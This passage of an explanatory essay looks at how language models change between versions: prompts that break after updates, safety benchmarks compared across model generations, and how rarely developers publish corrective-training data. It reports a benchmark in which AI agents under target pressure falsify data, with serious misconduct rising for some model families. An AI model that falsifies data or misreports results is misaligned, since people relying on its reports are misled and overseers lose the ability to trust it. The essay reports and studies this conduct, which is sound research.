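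The large losses look more like the losses from rewriting a program. The new program often lacks undocumented behaviour of the old one that customers may have relied on. A prompt tuned for GPT-4o mini is an undeclared consumer in Sculley and colleagues' sense. With a different prompt, which made the model answer a fixed set of questions about each passage, accuracy rose slightly after the same update. The damage therefore depended on the combination of prompt and model.

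Safety results are more mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents under pressure to meet a target in 40 invented workplace scenarios, some of which tempt them to falsify data. It compares older and newer models from nine families and reports that serious misconduct became less common in five and more common in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's from 6.3% to 21.2% between 5.1 and 5.5. AI judges scored all the runs, without human checks.

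Comparing only two versions can also hide setbacks. Gemma 3 gave harmful answers more often than Gemma 2, and Gemma 4 did so least of the three, though the researchers ran too few trials to be sure of the order. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in how securely models write code. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models, the gap between how often their code worked and how often it was also secure widened in a middle generation, then narrowed. The cause is unknown, but a setback followed by a recovery fits a mistake in one generation better than drift, which should produce a lasting decline.

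All these tests come from outside the companies, and none measures how much work a correction took. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that most safety research examines models at a single point in time. No developer appears to have published how much corrective data each of its models needed for the same fault, or the effect of removing old corrections one by one from the training data. The companies' own safety figures are also rarely comparable from one model to the next. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on five automated safety tests were within about a third of a percentage point of its predecessor's, but warned that it had improved the tests, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier model cards.
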